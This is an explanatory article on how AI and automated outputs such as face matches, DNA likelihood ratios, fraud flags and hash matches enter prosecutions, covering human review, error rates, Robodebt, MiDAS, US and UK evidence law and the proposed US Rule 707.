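# Human review of AI outputs used in prosecutions and other legal proceedings

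## How does an AI output become part of a prosecution?

In human review of AI outputs, a named person examines what the software has produced before anyone acts on it. In criminal justice, the software is usually a decision-support tool, which gives its user a flag, score, ranking, match or draft and leaves the decision to the user. The analyst is the person who works with the output and decides what to conclude from it, and may be a forensic scientist, a detective or a trained operator in a police office.

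Such tools are becoming common in policing. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a British government factsheet, lists facial recognition, triage of digital evidence, help with disclosure and transcription of witness statements among the uses with high potential, and leaves each chief officer to decide whether to adopt them. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 searches of stored face images in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. Most such outputs probably never reach court. Before one does, several people handle it, and each makes a different decision.

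*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) divides the criminal process of England and Wales into eight stages: community policing and offender management, intelligence, investigation, the charging decision, trial or guilty plea, sentencing, prison and parole, and probation. The first three stages are police work, and that is mainly where people use AI tools directly. This use also affects later stages, because prosecutors and courts rely on what the police collected.

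### From the search to the charge

Suppose a shop camera in London films a theft and nobody recognises the thief. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition*, the force's policy on searching stored images, splits the search into nine stages, and people make choices in several of them. A senior officer has already approved the library of images that the system may search. An operator submits the still from the shop camera, the software finds the faces in it, and the operator confirms which face the policy allows the force to search for. The software turns that face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with each template in the library to produce a similarity score. The operator then sees the possible matches in ranked order, judges whether any is viable, and decides whether to send it to the officer in charge of the case.

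The similarity score comes from a model, the mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output, and measures how alike two templates are on that model's scale. A score of 0.9 is easy to misread as a 90 per cent chance that the images show the same person, and it may not mean the same as 0.9 from another product. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the score below which the system discards a candidate.

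*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In it, the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind face searches in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among roughly 180,000 in a test database. With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of them, but a search without a threshold returns the nearest faces even when the person is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9 the laboratory saw no false positives (matches to people whom the system should not have flagged), but the share of searches that put the right person first fell to 91.9 per cent. At 0.8 false positives appeared, and their rate varied by ethnicity and sex. When the person searched for was absent from the database, the system returned a false candidate for 0.04 per cent of White subjects,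 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects; for Black women the rate was 9.9 per cent. The laboratory points out that such an error may harm someone whose photograph the police already hold, rather than the person in the submitted image. Its test photographs were mostly of good quality, so these rates should not be assumed to apply to blurred stills from security cameras.

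According to *Police use of facial recognition*, a Home Office guide for the public, the operator then passes a supposed match to an investigating officer, who makes further checks and follows the usual investigative process. At this point the match is a lead, which the police use to decide where to look next but nobody offers as proof. The officer decides whether to pursue the name or drop it. To build a case, the officer needs independent confirmation, meaning evidence for the same conclusion, such as a fingerprint on the till, that the police found without relying on the match. A shop assistant's agreement that the matched photograph looks like the thief is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the software picked that photograph for its likeness.

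The police may then decide whether to charge for less serious offences, while the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the national prosecuting authority, decides for more serious ones. According to Calder and colleagues, the prosecutor considers whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether the public interest requires a prosecution. The police prepare a summary of the case for the prosecutor. If they write that the suspect "was identified" without explaining how, the prosecutor may give a software match as much weight as an eyewitness identification.

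Disclosure, called discovery in the United States, is the prosecution's duty to give the defence relevant material, including material that weakens its own case. In England and Wales, as Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* explains, prosecutors must review what the investigation gathered, describe the unused material on a schedule, and identify anything that might reasonably undermine the prosecution or assist the accused. The other faces on the candidate list could well qualify. Under the CPS's *Disclosure Manual* (2018), a prosecutor deciding on a charge must already consider material outside the evidence that might affect the strength of the case. Experts instructed by the prosecution have their own disclosure obligations, described in the Expert Witness Institute's *CPS Guidance for Experts*.

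### In court

If the defendant pleads guilty, the case moves to sentencing without any cross-examination about the match. The output may still have influenced the plea, because defence lawyers advise on plea based on the evidence the prosecution has served.

A plea of not guilty leads to a trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt to a high standard. American courts call this standard proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and English judges usually explain it to juries as being sure that the defendant is guilty. In principle the defendant does not have to show that the software went wrong. In practice they may have to in England and Wales, where courts presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not.

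Admissibility is whether the court may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much that evidence should count. In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, the judge rules on admissibility and the jury decides the facts, including guilt. In the magistrates' courts, where over 90 per cent of criminal cases end, the same district judge or lay magistrates do both. Calder and colleagues observe that evidence could still influence the judge or magistrates who ruled it out. Judges in England and Wales can also exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair, under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

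American federal judges screen expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* lists the factors they weigh: whether the method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. A jury may still find evidence that passes this screen unpersuasive.

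What a witness may tell the court also depends on the kind of witness. A lay witness reports what he or she saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give an opinion, because training or experience supports conclusions that a jury could not reach unaided. The operator of a face search can testify as a lay witness that she submitted an image and received a ranked list. Operating the system does not qualify her to tell the jury how often it is wrong. The defence can expose that limit in cross-examination, when it questions the prosecution's witnesses.

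Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts restrict it largely because the jury cannot watch the speaker answer questions. Hearsay law in both the United States and England and Wales is chiefly about statements by people, so a wholly automatic reading may fall outside it and still leave the defence with nobody to question. A proposed US federal rule, Rule 707, would partly address this gap.

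### Four uses of an output

How much a person has to explain depends on what the prosecution does with the output. The face match above is a lead. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, reports that US agency policies forbid using a face-recognition result as sole proof of identity, and that trained examiners who are independent of the case team must review it by hand.

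When AI is used to sort documents, its output may never appear in the case. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* puts the average fraud case in England and Wales at over 4 million documents, and announces legislation to allow AI in disclosure work. Technology-assisted review is the established method for such quantities. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from their marks to predict relevance across the whole collection. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom* traces judicial acceptance of the method to two High Court decisions of 2016, both in civil proceedings. The court eventually sees an email or a bank record that anyone can read for themselves. The difficulty is that a person may never open the documents the software ranked low.

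An output can also be the evidence. STRmix is a program that interprets DNA samples, including mixtures from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are under one proposition than under the alternative. A ratio of 1,000 might mean that the DNA findings are a thousand times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. It does not mean that the odds that the defendant contributed are a thousand to one, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's exclusion of STRmix evidence and held the software reliable enough for its results to go before a jury. Afroze objects that the court did not require separate error rates for samples of differing complexity. Whether or not that objection is right, it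 concerns how the program works, which is the proper subject of dispute when its output is offered as proof.

Finally, AI can draft text that a person then signs. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tested ADA, a tool that used language models (software that generates text) to write witness statements from interviews. A witness who signs such a statement adopts it as their own account, and a reader may not know that software chose the words. AI-drafted statements can also be used after conviction. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026. A police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim personal statement, the document in which a victim describes the effects of a crime, and the prosecution relied on it at sentencing. Police forces in England and Wales have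 since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including for court statements, according to Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*.

The same tool can be put to more than one of these uses. ShotSpotter, an American system of microphones designed to detect gunfire, sends alerts to police dispatchers within seconds. An alert is a lead when it sends a patrol car to a street corner, and it becomes a measurement when a prosecutor offers it to prove that someone fired a gun there. The Blavatnik School of Government cites a 2024 audit in which roughly 87 per cent of alerts did not correspond to confirmed shootings. Some of those alerts may have been for real shootings that were never confirmed, so the figure may overstate the error rate. A police force might still accept many wasted journeys in return for a few quick arrivals, but a jury has no comparable reason to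 tolerate false alerts.

In the United States, automated systems compare full sets of ten fingerprints with minimal human oversight, unless the result will be used in a prosecution. The Drug Enforcement Administration uses models to classify the geographic origin of seized heroin and cocaine. So far, analysts have used the results as intelligence and prosecutors have not offered them in court. Cybercheck claims to place people at crime scenes by analysing publicly available data. Its results have been used both to help police identify suspects and as evidence in court. At an Ohio homicide trial, its founder said that its conclusions were 98.2 per cent accurate but gave no source for the number.

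A change in how an output is used can also be hard to see. In *United States v. Miller* (2021), a federal case in Virginia, the court treated a face-recognition result as a lead that a detective had confirmed, so the software did not have to meet the test for expert evidence. Afroze argues that the detective's identification came after the match and was anchored to it. If that is right, the jury heard the software's conclusion presented as the detective's own. Calling an output a lead is accurate only if the case would stand up without it.

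### What puts a human in the loop

With a human in the loop, an AI output affects no one until a person with the power to reject it has examined it. Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, call the opposite a "lights out" system, which accepts any pair of faces above the threshold as a match, as an electronic passport gate may do. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, quotes a related distinction from the UK's data protection rules, which define automated decision-making as a decision "based solely on automated processing".

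That word "solely" still allows a reviewer who adds nothing. An operator could receive the top-ranked face, confirm that the file opens and forward it to the detective without judging whether the match is right. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a more demanding arrangement in one force, where two members of staff check every face match independently and then discuss it. They can see both images, and if they decide that these show different people, they do not pass the match on.

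Analysts must be able to reject an AI output in practice, which depends on their organisation as well as the software. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many police tools, to design them so that the people overseeing them can decline to use the system, override its output or interrupt its operation. The EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed this duty to December 2027 for such tools. A design requirement cannot by itself ensure that analysts have the original material to compare with the output, or that their supervisors accept "no match" as a finished piece of work.

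## Why not let the system's output decide the case?

Checking every output takes staff time. Whether a tool that catches 95 per cent of offenders is reliable enough to use without those checks depends partly on how common the offence is among the people whose records it searches.

### Rare offences

Suppose a tax authority runs a fraud-detection tool over the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 committed fraud. The tool flags 95 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It finds 950 offenders and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent people. Only 8.7 per cent of the 10,940 people flagged are offenders. If the authority penalised everyone flagged, it would punish more than ten innocent people for each guilty one.

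The tool flags 95 per cent of offenders, but only 8.7 per cent of the people it flags are offenders. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for presenting the first kind of figure as if it were the second.

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio. A flag is 95 times more probable for an offender than for an innocent person (0.95 divided by 0.01), so it is useful evidence. But the odds that a given person was an offender were only 1 to 999 before the flag. Multiplying them by 95 gives odds of 95 to 999 after it, or roughly 1 to 10.5. If 100,000 of the million people had committed fraud, the same tool would flag 95,000 offenders and 9,000 innocent people, and 91 per cent of its flags would be correct. A prosecutor therefore cannot judge a flag from the tool's error rates alone.

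The authority could try to reduce the false positives by raising the tool's threshold, but that usually means missing more offenders. For even half the flags to be correct, the tool would have to flag fewer than one innocent person in a thousand. Alternatively, the authority could put every flagged record through a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first tool's, about 903 offenders and 100 innocent people would remain, and 90 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain shrinks if both tests can fail for the same reason. For example, an analyst who rereads the wrong wage figure that caused a false flag will probably make the same mistake.

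Automated checks on airline passengers in the European Union are a real example. Five out of six people flagged were wrongly identified, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), an article by the digital rights network EDRi. A list with many errors can still be useful to investigators. In the tax example, an investigator who picks a name from the list is about 87 times more likely to find an offender than one who picks a name at random. It is therefore reasonable to start an investigation from the list, but the list would be a very bad basis for deciding whom to fine.

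### Suspicion about a particular person

A more accurate tool would weaken the argument from rarity. But even if 95 per cent of its flags were correct, some people would still object to punishing everyone it flagged, because a flag may only mean that a person resembles others who offended. Police in England and Wales generally need reasonable grounds to suspect someone before they arrest them, and American police need probable cause, a reasonable factual basis for believing that the person committed a crime. Both standards concern the individual. Of every hundred people flagged, the five innocent ones would face the same evidence as the other 95, and they might have no act of their own to explain or deny.

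A DNA comparison concerns a trace that somebody left at a particular scene, and the defendant can offer an account of how it got there. A score based on someone's age, address and job concerns no event. So even if all evidence is a matter of probability, the fact that courts convict people on DNA does not show that they should convict on such a score. But software can also produce evidence about conduct, for instance by finding two invoices with the same number. The objection therefore applies to some outputs much more than others, depending on what information went into them.

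Offences also depend on facts that no database holds. Fraud generally requires dishonesty or an intention to deceive, while a payment record shows only that someone received too much money. Two government systems, in Australia and Michigan, show what can happen when officials act on such records alone.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

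The comparison relied on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns nothing and claims benefits for the first half of the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a job for the second half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits, although she reported her income correctly each time.

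An agency that claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed that burden, so people had to disprove the debt, often with old payslips. This could be hard because the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Someone who had lost the payslips, or whose former employer had closed, might have had no way to correct the scheme's income average.

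In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" as a method of determining entitlement. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes her finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Mortgage Business reported a narrower count of more than 400,000 people, against whom the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts. The New Daily (2023) reported that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year.

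Robodebt went wrong without artificial intelligence, using arithmetic simple enough for anyone to follow. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals had rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme was still running. Having a clerk approve each notice would not have helped if the clerk had simply repeated the averaging. The clerk would have needed the fortnightly pay records, and the authority to drop the debt if the agency could not get them.

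### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The state later reviewed the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results separately for cases the computer decided by itself and cases it referred to an investigator.

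| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In 62,784 cases the person had not appealed, and the state reversed about 70 per cent of them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that an earlier review of only some of the cases found the system wrong 93 per cent of the time. The 2017 figures are the better guide because they cover many more decisions.

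The error rate in the table is about half as high for the cases that went to investigators. The investigators may have helped, but those cases could have differed from the rest to begin with, so the table does not establish that they reduced errors. Involving a person was still not enough, since the state reversed 44 per cent of those findings as well.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud. In these cases the system may have correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks covered by the claim. This is similar to the Robodebt error, which also assigned income to weeks when the person did not earn it.

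People lost tax refunds and part of their wages before the state admitted its mistakes. It refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). Some of the accused may not have known what they had to answer, because a state audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud (FOX 17, 2016). The agency had said that employees would begin to double-check the system's findings in the autumn of 2015, about two years after the period under review began.

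### The case for automatic enforcement

People make mistakes too. They get tired, they have prejudices, and two officers may treat the same facts differently. Software applies the same rule to every case, which makes it easier to test and prevents an officer from letting off a friend. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, requiring a human decision could lead to more wrongful accusations.

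However, consistency is harmful when the rule is wrong. A faulty program can repeat one error across the country, as happened in the British Post Office's prosecutions based on its Horizon accounting software, whereas a careless investigator spoils only her own cases. The error can also look like corroboration, because hundreds of accounts with the same unexplained shortfall seem to support one another.

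Speed cameras are a good example of automatic enforcement that works. Many countries fine drivers based on a camera's reading, and the practice is widely accepted. The camera measures a physical quantity, and technicians can calibrate it against known speeds. In Great Britain, courts can accept the record only from a type of device that the government has approved. Some cameras also take two photographs, a fixed time apart, of the car passing over lines painted on the road, so that a person can work out the speed from the distance travelled.

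Speeding also requires no intention. Once the court knows the speed, the limit and the driver, it has little left to infer. The camera often cannot show who was driving, so the police in Great Britain ask the vehicle's registered keeper, who can be prosecuted for refusing to answer. Even this very successful form of automatic enforcement often relies on a person to identify the driver.

No technician can calibrate a fraud detector in this way, because nobody has a group of people whose honesty is known as exactly as a test car's speed. Statisticians do call a risk score calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 turn out to have offended. That is valuable, but it doesn't show which of those people belong to the other 30 per cent. Face recognition falls in between, because a laboratory can test it on photographs of known people, but not on every kind of image that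 the police submit.

Newer road cameras use AI to look for drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. In New South Wales, software screens the photographs and trained staff examine the ones it flags before the state issues a fine. English police forces that have tried similar cameras also have a person check the flagged images. They do this because the software's answer is an interpretation of the picture. A driver with one hand beside his ear, for example, may be holding a phone or scratching his head. The flag serves as a lead to the photograph, which is the evidence that the driver and the court can look at for themselves. Since staff see only the photographs the software flags, they can remove false positives but cannot find the offences it missed.

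### A file that nobody had opened

Google's system for finding child sexual abuse images is much closer to a speed camera than to a fraud detector, and American judges still disagree about what it allows the police to do. When a Google employee or contractor identifies an illegal image, the company computes a hash, a short string of characters, from the file's data. Two different files are extremely unlikely to produce the same hash. Google's computers then compare the hashes of newly uploaded files with those in its collection. If one matches, the company may report the file to a national clearing house without anyone looking at it. Police1, a news site for police officers, says 99.72 per cent of Google's reports come from this automated process.

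In *United States v. Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024), a federal appeal from New York, Google reported a file that Ryan Maher had uploaded to his email account, and the clearing house forwarded it to the state police. Nobody at either organisation had opened the file. A police investigator opened it without a warrant, saw that it showed the abuse of a young child, and described the image in an application to search Maher's accounts. She did not tell the judge that Google's report rested only on a computer match. Later searches found about 4,000 images and five videos.

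The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may repeat the search without a warrant, as long as they do not go beyond it. The government argued that the investigator had only repeated Google's search, but the judges disagreed. Google knew that two hashes matched, but it apparently had not kept the earlier image and could not say what either image showed. Its manager did not say in a statement which employee or contractor had classified the earlier image, or what that reviewer had to find. The investigator learned something new when she opened the file, so she needed a warrant.

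The court still upheld Maher's conviction under the good-faith exception, which allows evidence to remain in the case if the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. It also said the match might well have justified a warrant. The unchecked output could therefore have been reason enough to look at the file, even though it could not establish what the file contained.

The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). The judges reasoned that a computer comparing hashes was "almost surely less likely to slip up" than a person comparing pictures. They also stressed that a person had examined the original image, so they did not decide whether a search with no human involvement would count. The two courts differed partly because they had different evidence. Witnesses in *Brillhart* testified without contradiction that files with the same hash are the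 same file, whereas the government in *Maher* appears to have offered no evidence about the reliability of Google's particular technology.

That gap matters because some tools look for files that are merely similar to known ones. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's video software could flag a slightly altered copy, or a film that contained only part of a known one. The very low error rates that other courts had quoted were for exact matches. The judges could not tell which kind of match this was, and left the question open. They upheld the conviction because the detective had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's later advice that he needed no warrant.

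Appeals courts were already divided. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had taken the same side as *Brillhart*, and the Ninth the same side as *Maher*. Police1's *Your Google drive is not an open file cabinet* explains that the Fourth Circuit joined *Maher* in 2026, in a case where a detective had opened at least three files that nobody at Google had seen. It also reports that the Fourth Circuit, too, allowed the evidence. Wisconsin's highest court disagreed, holding that an automated scan can be a private search even if no person viewed the file, according to Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?*. The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed his petition for the justices' conference of 28 September 2026.

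The disagreement is about when the police need a judge's permission to look. In all of these cases an officer looked, and investigators then found further evidence.

### Legal limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent.

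When police and prosecutors handle data to investigate or prosecute crime, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. It requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A national parliament can therefore permit some automated decisions, and a person who is entitled to human intervention might not receive it until after the decision has been made.

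SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. In the resulting case (C-634/21), SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An official who nearly always follows a risk score might likewise struggle to call the decision her own. But the judgment interpreted the GDPR in a dispute about credit, and applying it to the police would mean extending it to a different law.

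The Court had already dealt with policing in case C-817/19, about the law under which airlines hand over passenger records. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), describes the law as requiring the systematic processing of a large amount of data about air travellers. Authorities compare the records with databases and with criteria set in advance. The Court let the law stand but interpreted it narrowly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the passage in which the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, because the criteria must be "pre-determined".

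It is unclear how much this forbids. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, calls the wording ambiguous and suggests that machine learning may be acceptable under very strict conditions. A model that learned from old records, then stayed fixed until a person approved a change, would not be modifying itself. But it might still raise another of the Court's concerns, that a passenger may be unable to challenge a result effectively if nobody can work out why the program flagged them.

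The judgment also requires a human to review each match individually. According to another article on Verfassungsblog (2023), countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules, the authorities must document the process, and the reviewer's conclusion must take precedence over the automated result. This goes further than a general right to human intervention because the review must happen before a match reaches the authorities that could act on it.

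Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having an employee merely forward the output should not be enough to avoid the restrictions on such decisions. The Act also allows more automated decisions, with tighter conditions for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify people. When the police make a significant decision automatically, they must normally tell the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The police can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The decision may already have affected someone by then, so this falls short of having a human in the loop.

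The United States has no general federal equivalent, but several states restrict face recognition. In Washington, Alabama and Maryland, police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, so a match alone cannot justify an arrest. The laws differ in what else they require. Washington's refers to other lawfully obtained information and evidence, while Maryland's calls for additional, independently obtained evidence. If a witness agrees with the photograph the software selected, that might therefore count for more in Washington than in Maryland.

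## Who has to explain the output in the witness box?

An investigator can act on a match without explaining how the software found it, but at trial a witness has to present the match as evidence, and the other side may ask that witness to explain it. In the United States, the rules on expert evidence and the defendant's right to confront witnesses determine what the witness must know. The rules in England and Wales more readily allow one expert to testify about another's work.

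### What Rule 702 requires

Under Rule 702, a party calling an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that rulemakers added the "more likely than not" standard to the text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

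The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a laboratory has tested its DNA program on mixtures from up to four people, and an analyst uses it on a stain left by six. The program may be reliable for the mixtures tested, but the evidence could still fail this requirement because nobody has shown that the program works on mixtures from six people.

Judges in civil cases can exclude an expert's testimony if the expert cannot explain the software behind it or justify how they used it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a Delaware patent case, a damages expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not say how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, but had no reason for giving equal weight to each of its inputs, including the number of inventors named on a patent. The judge excluded his testimony.

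In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over the management of a trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages. According to an article reprinted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), he could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had drawn on, or explain how it reached its figures. The court asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and got a different answer each time, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. The court had no way to tell whether all of the answers were wrong, which was a bigger problem than the spread of less than half a per cent, since that might not matter much in a claim for damages.

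New York's courts apply a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923) instead of Rule 702. It requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method. Washington State's courts use the same test, and in *State v. Puloka* (2024) a judge there applied it to AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka, who faced three murder charges after a shooting outside a bar, said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a film editor had sharpened with an AI program. The editor did not know what footage the program's makers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the new version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The program had added the extra pixels by estimating what should be there. The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video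 analysts did not generally accept the technique.

The editor in *Puloka* had decades of experience and could truthfully describe every step he had taken. But his expertise was in making footage look better, and the jury needed to know whether the added detail had been in front of the camera.

A record of the prompts would have helped the expert in *Weber*, but such records can also damage a witness. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom the manufacturer 3M hired after a fatal explosion in Houston. Opposing lawyers obtained about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30 per cent at fault, although nobody can say how much the chat history contributed. In a federal case in Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts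 as part of her methodology. That order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

### The witness who pressed the button

All of these people had to defend their methods because they appeared in court as experts. The operator of a face search can testify as a lay witness instead. Furman acknowledges that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when face-recognition evidence comes from someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Under Rule 902(13), a party can submit a computer's output with a written certificate instead of a witness.

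The output must still be authenticated, which is much easier. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result, but the judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find this. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had gone missing tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by posting it to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted it to her own address and tracked it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but a federal appeals court held that her testimony was sufficient.

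Her trial run was a sensible check, and for a tracking device it may be all a jury needs. But one correct answer is little evidence that a face-search program is reliable, because the program may succeed with a clear photograph and fail with a blurred one.

Some judges ask for more. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had taken from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. The accompanying certificate stated only that the files were copies from an electronic storage medium, and the prosecutors said they had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further evidence of accuracy, for example from someone with personal knowledge. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the Advisory Committee on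 Evidence Rules, wrote in a memorandum to the committee that it was risky to leave such questions to the mild standards on authentication.

### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a possible remedy, a proposed Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness. If the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person, the party offering it would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

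The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents claimants' lawyers, pointed out that courts routinely accept electronic health records and digital timecards without an expert. It doubted that judges would apply the rule as narrowly as the committee intended.

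The US Department of Justice saw no need for the rule. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association were among those who replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. *Gafford* and *Gogic* support their general point, though neither involved anything like a face match or a risk score offered as proof of guilt.

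A harder question was whether to admit AI evidence without any expert. Some commenters wanted an expert every time, while others considered that too strict because unbiased validation tests might show that a system is reliable. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, urged the committee to reject the draft, warning in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that it would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to the worry that the rule would help AI evidence get in without an expert by saying that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

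Roth is right about the present law, as *Gafford* shows. But a prosecutor who now calls an expert out of caution might stop once a rule sets out how to do without one. An expert-only rule, though, would also bind defendants, who often have less money for experts than the state does.

The committee's redraft of May 2026 tries to meet both concerns. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It is not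 obvious whether a program like STRmix meets this definition. It calculates from a statistical model that its designers wrote, and many people would call it ordinary software.

Under the redraft, the expert would explain the system to the judge at a hearing before trial, but the party could then show the output to the jury without calling the expert again. Furman concedes that the inability to cross-examine is "a concern", and the draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider warning juries not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) raises the same concern from the side of business in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It wanted the committee to discuss whether the opponent can meaningfully test such evidence at trial when no expert is there to answer questions. A warning from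 the judge seems a weak substitute for cross-examination, since it tells jurors that the output could be wrong but not how likely that is.

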